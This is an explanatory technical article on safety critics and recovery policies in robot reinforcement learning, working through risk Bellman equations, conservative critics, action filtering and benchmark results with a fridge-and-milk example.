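# Learned safety critics and recovery policies for robot reinforcement learning

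## What problem do safety critics and recovery policies solve?

A safety critic is a learned function that scores a robot's next action by the constraint violations likely to follow, such as a collision, a fall or a dropped object. A recovery policy is a second controller that takes over when the score gets too high and steers the robot back to safer states. Both are used in robot reinforcement learning, where a robot gets better at a task by trying things, some of which cause damage. They took roughly their current form in 2020, and since 2025 researchers have been adapting them to the large pretrained models that now control many general-purpose robots.

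### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a robot acts in steps. The *state* is a complete description of the situation at a given step. The robot usually gets only a partial *observation* of it, such as camera images and joint angles. The robot takes an *action*, like a small movement of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action, and it is now usually a neural network. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that measures how well the robot is doing. An *episode* is one run from start to finish.

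A good policy collects as much reward as possible over the whole episode. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Stanford's *0. RL Basics* gives a rule of thumb that the effective horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is about 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

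A *value function* gives the discounted reward expected from a state if the robot follows a given policy. An action-value function, $Q(s,a)$, gives the discounted reward expected if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. Under the Bellman equation, which OpenAI's introductory *Part 1* explains, the value of a starting point is the reward expected there plus the value of wherever the robot lands next.

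$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action the policy takes there. A *critic* is a network that learns to output such values. A safety critic is a critic that uses violations in place of rewards.

To find out whether another behaviour would earn more reward, the robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. This is called *exploration*. In a video game, its only downside is the computing time it takes.

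### Milk in a crowded fridge

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) describes a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the carton tips over, it may break, and somebody has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can continue. The robot learns nothing during the cleanup, so spills also slow down its learning.

Suppose the fridge is crowded, with a jar in front of the milk, and a touch sensor reports 1 when the arm hits anything except the carton and 0 otherwise. A signal like this is easy to supply. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to be Safe* that people can easily tell when a robot has fallen or dropped something, but that it is hard to list in advance every condition that leads to such a failure.

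The sensor detects the collision too late for the robot to prevent it. Suppose that at step 20 the gripper goes in at an angle that leaves the forearm too little room. For the next nine steps the sensor reads 0. At step 30 the forearm hits the jar with the momentum of the whole arm, and the sensor reads 1. The jar is already tipping over, so stopping the motors can't save it. The mistake was the action at step 20, but even a perfect sensor could not have identified it, because nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. To avoid that action, the robot needs an estimate at step 20 of what will happen at step 30.

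### Reward under a limit on cost

Penalizing spills in the reward requires choosing the size of the penalty. A fast but clumsy policy can still score highest if the penalty is small, while a very large one may make leaving the fridge shut the highest-scoring policy. Any fixed penalty determines how many milk deliveries make up for one broken jar, and nobody knows the right number beforehand.

The standard alternative keeps the two accounts apart. It is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman and call the prevalent formalism in the field. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward and a discount factor. The constrained version adds a safety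 cost $c$ and a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the expected discounted reward of an episode under policy $\pi$, the average of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and $C(\pi)$ is the same average with each step's cost in place of its reward.

The goal is to find the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays within $d$. The usual method uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to weight the cost, which changes the training signal from $r$ to $r - \lambda c$. The weight rises while the policy exceeds its cost limit and falls while the policy stays under it, so training finds the right balance between reward and cost.

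Thananjeyan and colleagues use a special case that makes the numbers easy to read. Their cost is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere, and the episode ends at the first violation, so the total can never exceed 1. Without discounting, the expected total cost is then just the probability that the episode ends in a violation. A limit of 0.05 allows a spill in one attempt out of twenty. (Discounting blurs this a little, since a distant spill then counts for less than a near one.)

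The limit applies to an average, which is a weakness. If costs can add up within an episode, a policy that incurs no cost in nineteen episodes and a cost of 20 in the next still meets an undiscounted limit of 1 per episode. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with constraints that must hold at every step, such as a motor's torque limit, which can ruin the hardware if exceeded even once. They note that learning algorithms have difficulty satisfying such constraints, and that engineers often enforce them with a separate safety filter, which checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones.

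### Pretrained robot models

Many robot policies now start from pretrained models. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In the usual design, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder turns the images into features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the motor commands. Developers first train the encoder and language model on images and text from the internet, then train the whole model to reproduce recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, a popular open model with 7 billion parameters, learned from 970,000 demonstrations. The objective in this kind of plain imitation has no term that treats a collision as worse than any other departure from the demonstration.

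Many of these models predict an *action chunk*, a short run of future actions computed from one observation. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before making a new observation. If the jar shifts after the second movement, the remaining movements are still based on the old observation. A safety critic built to judge one action at a time must therefore be adapted to score the whole chunk or interrupt it.

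*Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained policy further, which changes its weights. Li and colleagues write that changing all the weights of a model this size takes more computing power than most users have, and that the common remedy is to train small added matrices while keeping most of the original parameters fixed. In a *frozen policy*, none of the weights change, so any added safety has to come from components around it.

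The word "frozen" can also describe part of a model. DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (November 2026) reported on NEO-VLA, a new model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia. It completed 90.9% of tasks on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, with its vision-and-language backbone frozen, and 95.3% after full fine-tuning. Even with the backbone frozen, the policy was still being trained, because training updated the module that turns the backbone's features into actions.

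### A violation is not a failure

If the gripper misses the milk, the robot has failed at its task but harmed nothing. Most robot benchmarks would score it as a success if the robot brought the milk but knocked the jar off the shelf on the way out.

Robot policies often complete a task while breaking safety rules. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 VLA policies on existing simulated tasks and checked the recorded movements against safety rules. A run broke a rule if, for instance, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, a bystander object moved more than 5 millimetres, or a held object tilted more than 15 degrees in transport. Fifteen of the policies succeeded at over 90% of the tabletop tasks but still broke a rule in 18 to 28% of episodes. In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs contained a violation. The more capable model was not always safer. GR00T-N1.7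 beat OpenVLA by 24.8 percentage points on tabletop success but had a lower share of safe episodes, 72.0% against 77.4%.

These percentages depend on where the thresholds are set. Moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres is hardly an accident, but it counts the same in these rates as a 500-newton blow. Fan and colleagues therefore report a separate severity score, and they describe their thresholds as stand-ins for use in simulation.

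A robot can also fail at a task safely. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that practically no policy could complete. A model fine-tuned with safety costs had an average cost of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for one fine-tuned only for task success.

A predictor of task failure therefore cannot replace a safety critic, because it would flag the empty gripper but miss the broken jar.

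### Four things to do with a prediction

Predicting danger prevents harm only if some part of the system acts on the prediction. There are four main ways to do this.

The prediction can serve as a *penalty in the training objective*. The training algorithm multiplies the predicted cost by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the reward. Over many episodes, the policy shifts towards approaches that leave room for the forearm. (Many methods penalise the recorded cost directly and use a critic only to estimate its long-run total.) The robot can run without the critic once training ends.

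*Rejection* happens at run time. The policy proposes an action, the critic scores its risk, and the robot does not carry out the action if the score is over the threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues set the probability of every such action to zero and sample from the rest. This works only if an acceptable action remains. When the forearm is already wedged behind the jar, every movement the task policy is likely to propose may be too risky.

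This is the reason for *handover*. When the risk passes the threshold, a recovery policy chooses the action instead, for example drawing the arm back out, and the task policy resumes once the risk has dropped. The recovery policy needs no information about the milk or the task's reward. Recovery RL is named after this arrangement.

The fourth use is as a *gate* on the training signal. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) trains a critic to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. The policy learns from the task reward alone when the critic estimates that it can, and otherwise learns only to get back to safety. A penalty, by contrast, mixes task reward and safety cost in every update. The trained policy runs without the critic.

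Rejection and handover work while the robot is moving, so they can protect a frozen policy. Penalties and gates change the policy's weights, so they need a policy that can be fine-tuned. *SafeDojo* (2026) makes a similar distinction for VLAs between intervening at inference time and aligning the policy itself, and adds a category for methods that improve the robot's perception.

Real systems often combine these uses. Srinivasan and colleagues use the same critic to reject risky actions and to constrain the policy's updates. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, combine a handover with a penalty. When an action looks too risky, they hand control to a backup policy and record the attempt in the training data as if it had ended there with a reward of −1. Even ShieldVLA keeps a weight on its safety signal that rises when average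 cost exceeds a budget, much as a Lagrange multiplier does, though the weight applies only where the gate has shut off the reward.

### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

A robot might smash four hundred jars during training and end up spilling milk only once in a thousand attempts. Whether the method was safe depends on whether one counts the training or only the final policy. Wagener and colleagues observe that the usual Lagrangian methods eventually reach a safe policy but don't guarantee the safety of the policies they try during training. Srinivasan and colleagues want the risk limit to hold throughout training on the new task.

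According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), benchmarks mostly report the reward and cost of the final policy. Achiam and Amodei proposed an alternative measure, the average cost over the whole of training, which includes damage done while the robot is learning. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Failures during training matter more on a physical robot, where they break real jars, than in a simulator, where much safety training for VLAs happens. A safeguard can also be present during training but absent afterwards. Wagener and colleagues remove theirs at deployment and prove that the resulting policy is about as safe as the backup policy, up to the error left over from training. The policy may perform worse, however, because the robot never explores past the points where the safeguard intervenes. The possible loss grows with how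 often the best policy would have triggered the safeguard.

Once a policy is frozen, the only remaining safety concern is how it behaves in deployment. A safety critic added to it still needs examples of violations to learn to predict them, and someone has to stage these, simulate them or find them in old logs.

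## How does a critic learn to foresee a violation?

To prevent the fridge collision at step 30, a safety critic has to give the action at step 20 a high risk score, even though the sensor still reads 0 right after that action. It learns this from a version of the Bellman equation, which passes information from later steps back to earlier ones.

The idea of a safety critic is older than the term. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, first published in 2005, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) defined the risk of a policy as the probability that it enters an "error state". They treated this risk as a second value function alongside the one for reward, and tested the approach on a feed tank upstream of a distillation column.

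### The risk Bellman equation

Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at step $t$ violates the constraint, and 0 otherwise. The critic should output the expected discounted sum of these signals from now on:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_t + \gamma\, c_{t+1} + \gamma^2 c_{t+2} + \dots\right]$$

Everything after $c_t$ is $\gamma$ times the same sum started one step later, and that later sum is just the critic's value at the next step. If $c_t$ is 1, the episode ends there and the rest of the sum is zero. One line covers both cases, and Srinivasan and colleagues and Thananjeyan and colleagues use it in nearly identical form:

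$$Q(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

If a state already violates the constraint, $c = 1$, so the risk is 1 and the factor $(1-c)$ removes the future-risk term. In any other state, $c = 0$ and the risk is $\gamma$ times the expected risk at the next step. The expectation averages over the possible next states $s'$ and the actions $a'$ that the policy might take there.

The episode ends at the first violation, so the score at $\gamma = 1$ is the probability of a violation, as in the constrained problem described earlier. If the episode continued while the arm scraped along the jar for three steps, the score would be 3.

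With a discount factor below 1, the score is no longer that probability, because a collision $k$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain collision ten steps ahead scores 0.35, the same score as a 39% chance of a collision at the next step.

The discounted score can still be read as a probability, though of a different event. If the episode has a $1-\gamma$ chance of stopping at random after every step, the score is the probability that the collision comes before the random stop. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this reading, in which the discount factor is the chance of continuing to the next step.

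So a low score limits only the risk in the near future. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a score of 0.1, the chance of a violation within three steps could still be as high as 29% (0.1 divided by $0.7^3$), and a violation seven steps ahead could be certain. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extend the theory of constrained training to limits on the probability that a whole episode stays safe. They note that a limit on expected cumulative cost can imply a limit on this probability, but the two are not equivalent.

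### Fitting a network to the equation

The robot cannot compute the expectation, because it doesn't know the probabilities of the next states. It has recorded transitions instead, each with a state, an action, the next state and the violation signal. For each transition the training algorithm computes a target $y$ and adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error:

$$y = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a') \qquad\qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\hat{Q}(s,a) - y\right)^2$$

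Here $\hat{Q}$ is the critic in training and $\bar{Q}$ is the *target network*, a copy of the critic that lags behind it. The training target includes an estimate for the next step. If $\hat{Q}$ supplied that estimate, every update would also move the target, and errors could build on each other. Because $\bar{Q}$ changes slowly, the target stays nearly fixed. In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' experiments, each update moved the copy's weights 0.5% of the way towards the critic's current weights.

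Suppose the only data is the run with the broken jar, the critic is a simple table, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The first pass over the data sets the value at step 30 to 1. The second pass sets step 29 to 0.9, the third sets step 28 to 0.81, and the eleventh sets step 20 to 0.35. The action at step 20 gets a score even though no transition contains both that action and the collision.

A neural network also gives similar scores to similar situations, so one broken jar raises the estimated risk of other bad angles too. This lets the network learn from a few violations. But it also scores actions unlike any in the data, and those scores may be badly wrong.

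### The discount sets the warning time

If a violation is certain to happen in $k$ steps, the critic's correct output is $\gamma^k$. The critic gives a warning when this output exceeds the risk threshold $\varepsilon$, which happens when $k$ is less than $\ln\varepsilon / \ln\gamma$. With a threshold of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the warning comes 6 steps ahead ($0.9^6 = 0.53$, while $0.9^7 = 0.48$). With $\gamma = 0.99$, it comes 68 steps ahead.

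In the fridge example, the first setting raises the alarm at step 24, four steps after the mistake. That is early enough only if the arm can still back out. The warning is even shorter when the violation is uncertain. If the collision is only 60% likely, the alarm comes one step before it.

The discounts in the 2020 papers were low, and so their warnings were short. Here are some of their settings with the warning each one gives of a certain violation:

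| Setting | Discount factor | Risk threshold | Steps of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, physical surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues, moving obstacle, planned recovery | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |

Both groups tuned these numbers. A higher discount factor gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics' scores and found that too high a value makes the risk "bleed" across the map, until safe and unsafe states look alike. At 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen in 5 steps scores 0.95 and one that is certain to happen in 30 steps scores 0.74, so a modest estimation error can hide the difference. If an untrained policy crashes in nearly every episode, a critic with a discount factor close to 1 will correctly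 assign high risk to nearly every state, so its scores don't help in choosing an action.

Some newer critics set the warning time directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to classify whether a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a fall. They label each recorded state by what happened in the following $H$ steps. A fall near the end of the window gets less weight in training than an imminent one, because it is less closely connected to the present state. They found much the same trade-off, in that longer windows caught more of the slowly developing falls but made the critics harder to train, and these critics could become too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

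### Whose behaviour does the critic score?

The next action $a'$ in the equation comes from a policy, so the risk of an action depends on what that policy does afterwards. Reaching past the jar with two centimetres to spare is safe if a careful policy completes the movement but dangerous if the next movements are random.

Suppose the careful policy hits the jar in 2% of such reaches and an untrained one in 40%. If half of the recorded continuations come from each, a critic that learns from them without discounting will estimate the risk at 21%. With a threshold of 10%, the robot would then refuse the reach, even though its current policy would hit the jar only 2% of the time.

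Srinivasan and colleagues faced this problem because their learning algorithm reuses experience from every stage of training, including the random early stage, which they needed because it contained the violations. They had the critic score the filtered policy, which never takes an action that the critic rates above the risk threshold. A safe action keeps its low score because the filtered policy follows it with other safe actions. This definition is circular, because the critic's scores determine the filtered policy, which in turn determines the correct scores. They therefore trained the two together, collecting runs with the current filter and updating the critic on those runs.

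As they describe in an appendix, their code departs from this by taking the next action in the training target from the *unfiltered* policy, even though the filter was on while the robot collected data. Early in training, the critic scored most actions as likely failures, so a filter based on those scores would have rejected most of the safe ones. In principle, the critic therefore estimates the unfiltered policy's risk, which is usually higher than the filtered policy's. To keep the estimate close to current behaviour, they trained the critic on a small separate store of recent runs.

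Thananjeyan and colleagues score the task policy and recovery policy as a pair, since that is what actually controls the robot. If the recovery policy can usually rescue the robot after a risky movement, the movement gets a low score. The score is only valid while that recovery policy is present, so a robot that kept the critic but dropped the recovery policy would underestimate its risk. (A reachability critic instead assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step on.)

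The difficulty disappears if the behaviour never changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026) uses *options*, fixed routines such as "drive to the next intersection" that a high-level policy starts and then leaves to run. Its critic estimates the probability that the whole routine finishes safely. The probability that the routine continues after each step replaces the discount factor, so the estimate covers exactly the time the routine lasts. Because the routine is fixed, its risk does not depend on the high-level policy, and runs collected under any such policy can train the critic. A frozen robot policy should offer the same advantage, at least until a safety filter starts to change what the robot does.

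### Where the violations come from

If a critic's training data contains no violations, such as a broken jar, nothing in that data teaches it to output anything but zero. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that learning a risk function step by step requires repeated visits to error states, such as helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies.

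A critic can learn from violations collected in a practice environment where failure does little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues first had a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk at 0.3 metres per second, letting it fall freely, and then used the resulting critic while the robot learned to walk at 0.4. During practice the robot favoured actions that scored just below the threshold, because these reveal the most about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. For real robots, they suggest practising at low speed or with a person present. The critic's reliability depends on how much practice overlaps with the real task, and their safety proof assumes that the practice data covers every state and action the robot later encounters.

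Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately caused violations. In the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where the gripper had to pull one block out from among others, they guided it to the target block and added random noise to its movements once it was close, so it often knocked something over. Only 363 of the 20,000 transitions they recorded for this task contained a violation, compared with 649 of 6,000 for the physical surgical robot.

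On the block task, this first stage still worked well with only 1,000 transitions, which would contain about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same, but results got much worse with fewer. Skipping the stage hurt far more than not updating the critic and recovery policy afterwards. On the physical robot, the violation signal came from a separate neural network trained to detect collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions, so any mistake it made went directly into the critic's targets.

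Old logs can also help if someone labels them. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated car 1,000 recorded transitions, each labelled safe or unsafe depending on whether the car was inside a trap. This substantially reduced failures during later training. They warn that such labelling is expensive, so they kept the number of transitions small.

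A critic with no earlier data has to learn from violations that occur while the robot learns the task. Ascari and colleagues compared this approach with training the critic beforehand, using a simulated grid-based city. On their larger map, the critic trained beforehand led to almost no violations during task training. The critic that learned during the task still cut violations by 87% compared with the same learner without a safeguard. The comparison counts only violations during task training, not any that occurred while the first critic was being prepared.

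As the policy improves, violations become rare and new safe data crowds out the old accidents, so the critic's predictions of danger can deteriorate. Ju and colleagues store unsafe transitions separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from them, so the critic keeps training on falls from early in the process.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Even with good data, a critic will underestimate the risk of some actions. Those errors matter most because a robot that looks for low-risk actions will tend to pick the ones whose risk the critic has underestimated. To guard against this, Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher risk estimate.

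Bharadhwaj and colleagues change the training loss. They start from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. It addresses the opposite problem, in which a reward critic overestimates an action that rarely appears in the data and the policy then chooses that action for a reward it won't receive. The method adds a loss term that lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the ordinary Bellman error anchors the values of actions in the data, so the added term mostly affects unfamiliar actions.

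For a safety critic the dangerous error is in the other direction, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the added term:

$$\min_Q\ \ \alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\ a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\right]$$

$D$ is the stored data, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the usual target. Because the first expectation has a minus sign, minimising the loss raises the estimated risk of actions the policy would choose. The second expectation lowers the estimated risk of actions in the data, and the squared error keeps those estimates near their targets. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the first two expectations change the estimates.

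For a critic that is just a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the shift. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the action makes up a share $\beta(a)$ of the data in that state, then

$$Q(a) = y(a) + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

Take $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, and an action with a target of 0.1 that makes up 20% of the data. If the policy now chooses it 30% of the time, its risk score rises to 0.35. If the policy chooses it 18% of the time, the score *falls* to 0.05. The formula guarantees an overestimate on average over the actions the policy takes, but not for every single action. That's a real gap for a robot that accepts or rejects actions one at a time. (A neural network won't follow the formula exactly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried $\alpha$ at 0.05 and 5 and got nearly the same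 performance, so the precise strength seems to have mattered little on their tasks.)

Another way to err towards caution is to train several critics and rely on those that predict more danger. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four critics and takes the worst-case prediction, which adds caution wherever they disagree. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their conservative critic with an ensemble of 20 critics. Both eventually brought failures close to zero, but the conservative critic did so much earlier in training.

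Caution can reduce task performance. If the critic overestimates risk too much, no action passes the threshold and the robot stops moving. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the threshold to $1-\gamma$ times the gap between the permitted and the recent failure rate. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted rate of 0.03, it can never exceed 0.0003, so even a small overestimate can rule out every action. They therefore let the robot draw at most 100 candidate actions and, if none passes, take the least risky one. The robot also learned its task more slowly when they permitted fewer failures.

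Also being pessimistic about reward makes this worse. *COP-Q* (2026) reports that separate cautious estimates of reward and safety can hold back reward learning in difficult navigation tasks. Its method uses the correlation between the two estimates to be less cautious about reward while staying cautious about safety.

Overestimating risk also doesn't protect the robot from the start. Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw quite a few failures with the permitted failure rate set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate dropped quickly after about 500 episodes.

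## What happens when the critic rejects an action?

When an action's risk score is too high, the robot still has to do something. The simplest option is to get another action from the same policy. A policy for continuous movements usually outputs a probability distribution, such as a bell curve over gripper positions, so the robot can draw from it repeatedly and get a different movement each time. Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL; Srinivasan et al., 2020) and Conservative Safety Critics (Bharadhwaj et al., 2020) both work this way.

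### Choosing among the actions that pass

At every step, SQRL draws several candidate actions from the policy and discards those whose risk is above the threshold. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring actions the policy makes more probable. If no candidate passes, the robot takes the least risky one.

Suppose the robot at the fridge draws four movements and the threshold is 0.1:

| Movement | Probability under the policy | Risk score | Chance that the robot takes it |
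|---|---|---|---|
| Straight in | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0% |
| Slightly left | 0.25 | 0.08 | 62.5% |
| Further left | 0.10 | 0.04 | 25% |
| Pause | 0.05 | 0.02 | 12.5% |

The three movements that pass have a total probability of 0.40, and dividing each one's probability by 0.40 gives the last column. The robot will probably go slightly left, even though pausing is safer. With a threshold of 0.01, nothing would pass and the robot would pause.

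Other methods choose differently among the actions that pass. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) takes the one with the highest estimated value for the task, and also falls back on the least risky action if none passes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues give two versions of their rule. In their pseudocode, the robot draws actions until one passes, then takes it. In the version they say they used in practice, it draws 100 actions and takes the least risky of those that pass, or the least risky of all if none does. The least risky action that passes is also the least risky of all 100, so in this version the threshold has no effect on what the robot does, and at the fridge it would pause.

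### Practice task, then target task

SQRL trains in two phases. The first, the practice task, produces a policy and a critic. In the second, the robot starts from that policy and learns the target task while the critic filters every action. The pseudocode for this phase updates the policy but not the critic.

The second phase also adds a safety term to the training objective. Leaving out a term that keeps the policy's actions varied, the policy maximises

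$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \nu\,\big(\varepsilon - \hat{Q}(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the risk threshold and $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which here responds to the predicted risk of the policy's own actions. The filter blocks risky actions at run time, and this term trains the policy to propose fewer of them.

SQRL both filters and penalises, and Thananjeyan and colleagues describe it as the Lagrangian method with a filter added. To measure the critic's contribution, Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with ordinary reinforcement learning that had the same two phases but no safety critic. Because this comparison removes the filter and the penalty together, it shows their combined effect but not how much each contributes.

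### How often the robots failed

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent on a flat map had to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. The shortest route was a narrow bridge between the pits, but random noise in the agent's movements could push it off. The agent could also take a slower route around the pits. Every method they tested learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, falling in 1% of attempts.

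The second was the Minitaur, the four-legged robot that practised a slow walk before learning a faster one. It fell about 5% of the time while learning with SQRL, and about three times as often without a safety critic. Learning was also steadier with SQRL. Without the critic, the robot's performance repeatedly dropped sharply as it tried new behaviours, some of which ended in an early fall.

In the third experiment, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. The hand practised quarter turns, then had to make turns 50% larger in the target task. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but the unconstrained policy rotated it better. Srinivasan and colleagues attributed this to SQRL's policy having become too cautious.

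They also varied the threshold on the lava map, with stronger noise than in the main experiment. At 0.05 the agent walked around the pits, and at 0.2 it crossed between them. They describe 0.2 as a maximum failure probability, but the critic discounts future failures, by a factor of 0.65 per step on this map, so a fall that is certain to happen in four steps scores 0.18 and passes. With a threshold of 0.05, even a certain fall six steps ahead would still be rejected. Raising the threshold therefore makes the agent accept more risk and gives it less warning of a fall.

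### Four assumptions, and a real robot

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the robot tries while learning the target task keeps its discounted risk of failure below the threshold $\varepsilon$. If the critic is exactly right about the filtered policy, this follows almost immediately, because every action that passes has a risk below $\varepsilon$ and so their average does too. How useful the theorem is in practice depends on its four assumptions, which the researchers say they did not make in their experiments.

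The first is that *the critic is exact* for every state and action the robot has experienced. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a critic of the SQRL type on a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas around a motherboard. The critic flagged 58% of the unsafe runs, so a filter using it would miss about two in five. It left 81% of the safe runs alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

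The second is that *no action carries a small risk of immediate failure*. Any action that can lead straight to failure must do so with a probability above $\varepsilon$. With SQRL's default threshold of 0.1, this assumption excludes a robot whose grip has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, and such robots are common. At the default discount factor of 0.7, the 1% slip gives a score of about 0.02, so the filter allows the action at every step, but the robot has a 63% chance of dropping its load within 100 steps. Even an action that satisfies the assumption can get through. A 12% chance of immediate failure can score as little as 0.084, because the discount applies even to a failure on the next step.

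The third assumption is that *practice covers everything* the robot meets later. A real robot will eventually face a new object or a slippery floor. When Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and changed the cable layout, the critic's balanced accuracy dropped from 0.70 to 0.58. SQRL's experiments also tested this assumption, since the target tasks required faster walking and larger turns than the practice tasks. The robots still failed less often than they did without a critic, so a filter can help even when the theorem doesn't apply.

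The fourth is that *a safe action always exists*. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state "irrecoverable" if nothing has gone wrong yet but every sequence of actions leads to a violation. Their example is a car too close to a pedestrian to stop. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 12 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, no action will prevent a collision.

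The fourth assumption, as Srinivasan and colleagues word it, doesn't rule this out. It requires only an action with some chance of leading to a next state that is not itself a failure, and the braking car has one until just before it hits the pedestrian. But the filter needs an action whose *long-run* risk is below the threshold, so it has to reject the dangerous approach while the car can still stop.

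Thomas and colleagues assume that an irrecoverable state leads to a violation within a limited number of steps, so looking a short way ahead is enough. Their method uses a learned model of the robot's movements to predict the next few steps and heavily penalises predicted violations. In simulated locomotion tasks, looking ten steps ahead worked slightly better than looking five. The method earned comparable reward with far fewer violations than several safe-learning methods without such a model, including SQRL.

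### A threshold that follows the failure rate

SQRL keeps its threshold fixed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues recalculate theirs after each round of data collection:

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - V)$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $V$ is the average failure rate in the previous round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.1$ and $V = 0.05$,

$$\varepsilon = 0.01 \times (0.1 - 0.05) = 0.0005$$

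The robot has 0.05 of its allowance left, and the formula spreads this over an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which gives a very strict threshold of about 0.0005. An action with a 0.1% chance of failure at the next step scores about 0.001, twice the threshold, so the critic would have to distinguish scores that differ by less than a thousandth.

If the robot fails in 15% of episodes, the threshold becomes $0.01 \times (0.1 - 0.15) = -0.0005$. A risk score can't be negative, so no action should pass, and the robot takes the least risky candidate at every step until its failure rate drops. Training starts nearly the same way, because the algorithm initially sets $V$ equal to $\chi$, which makes the threshold zero. Becoming more cautious after too many failures makes sense, but the robot then depends entirely on the critic's ranking when the failures suggest that the critic may be wrong.

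### What the bound allows

The threshold formula comes from a proof about how often the *next* policy will fail. Theorem 1 states that, with high probability, its failure rate after an update satisfies

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + U, \qquad \text{where } U = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

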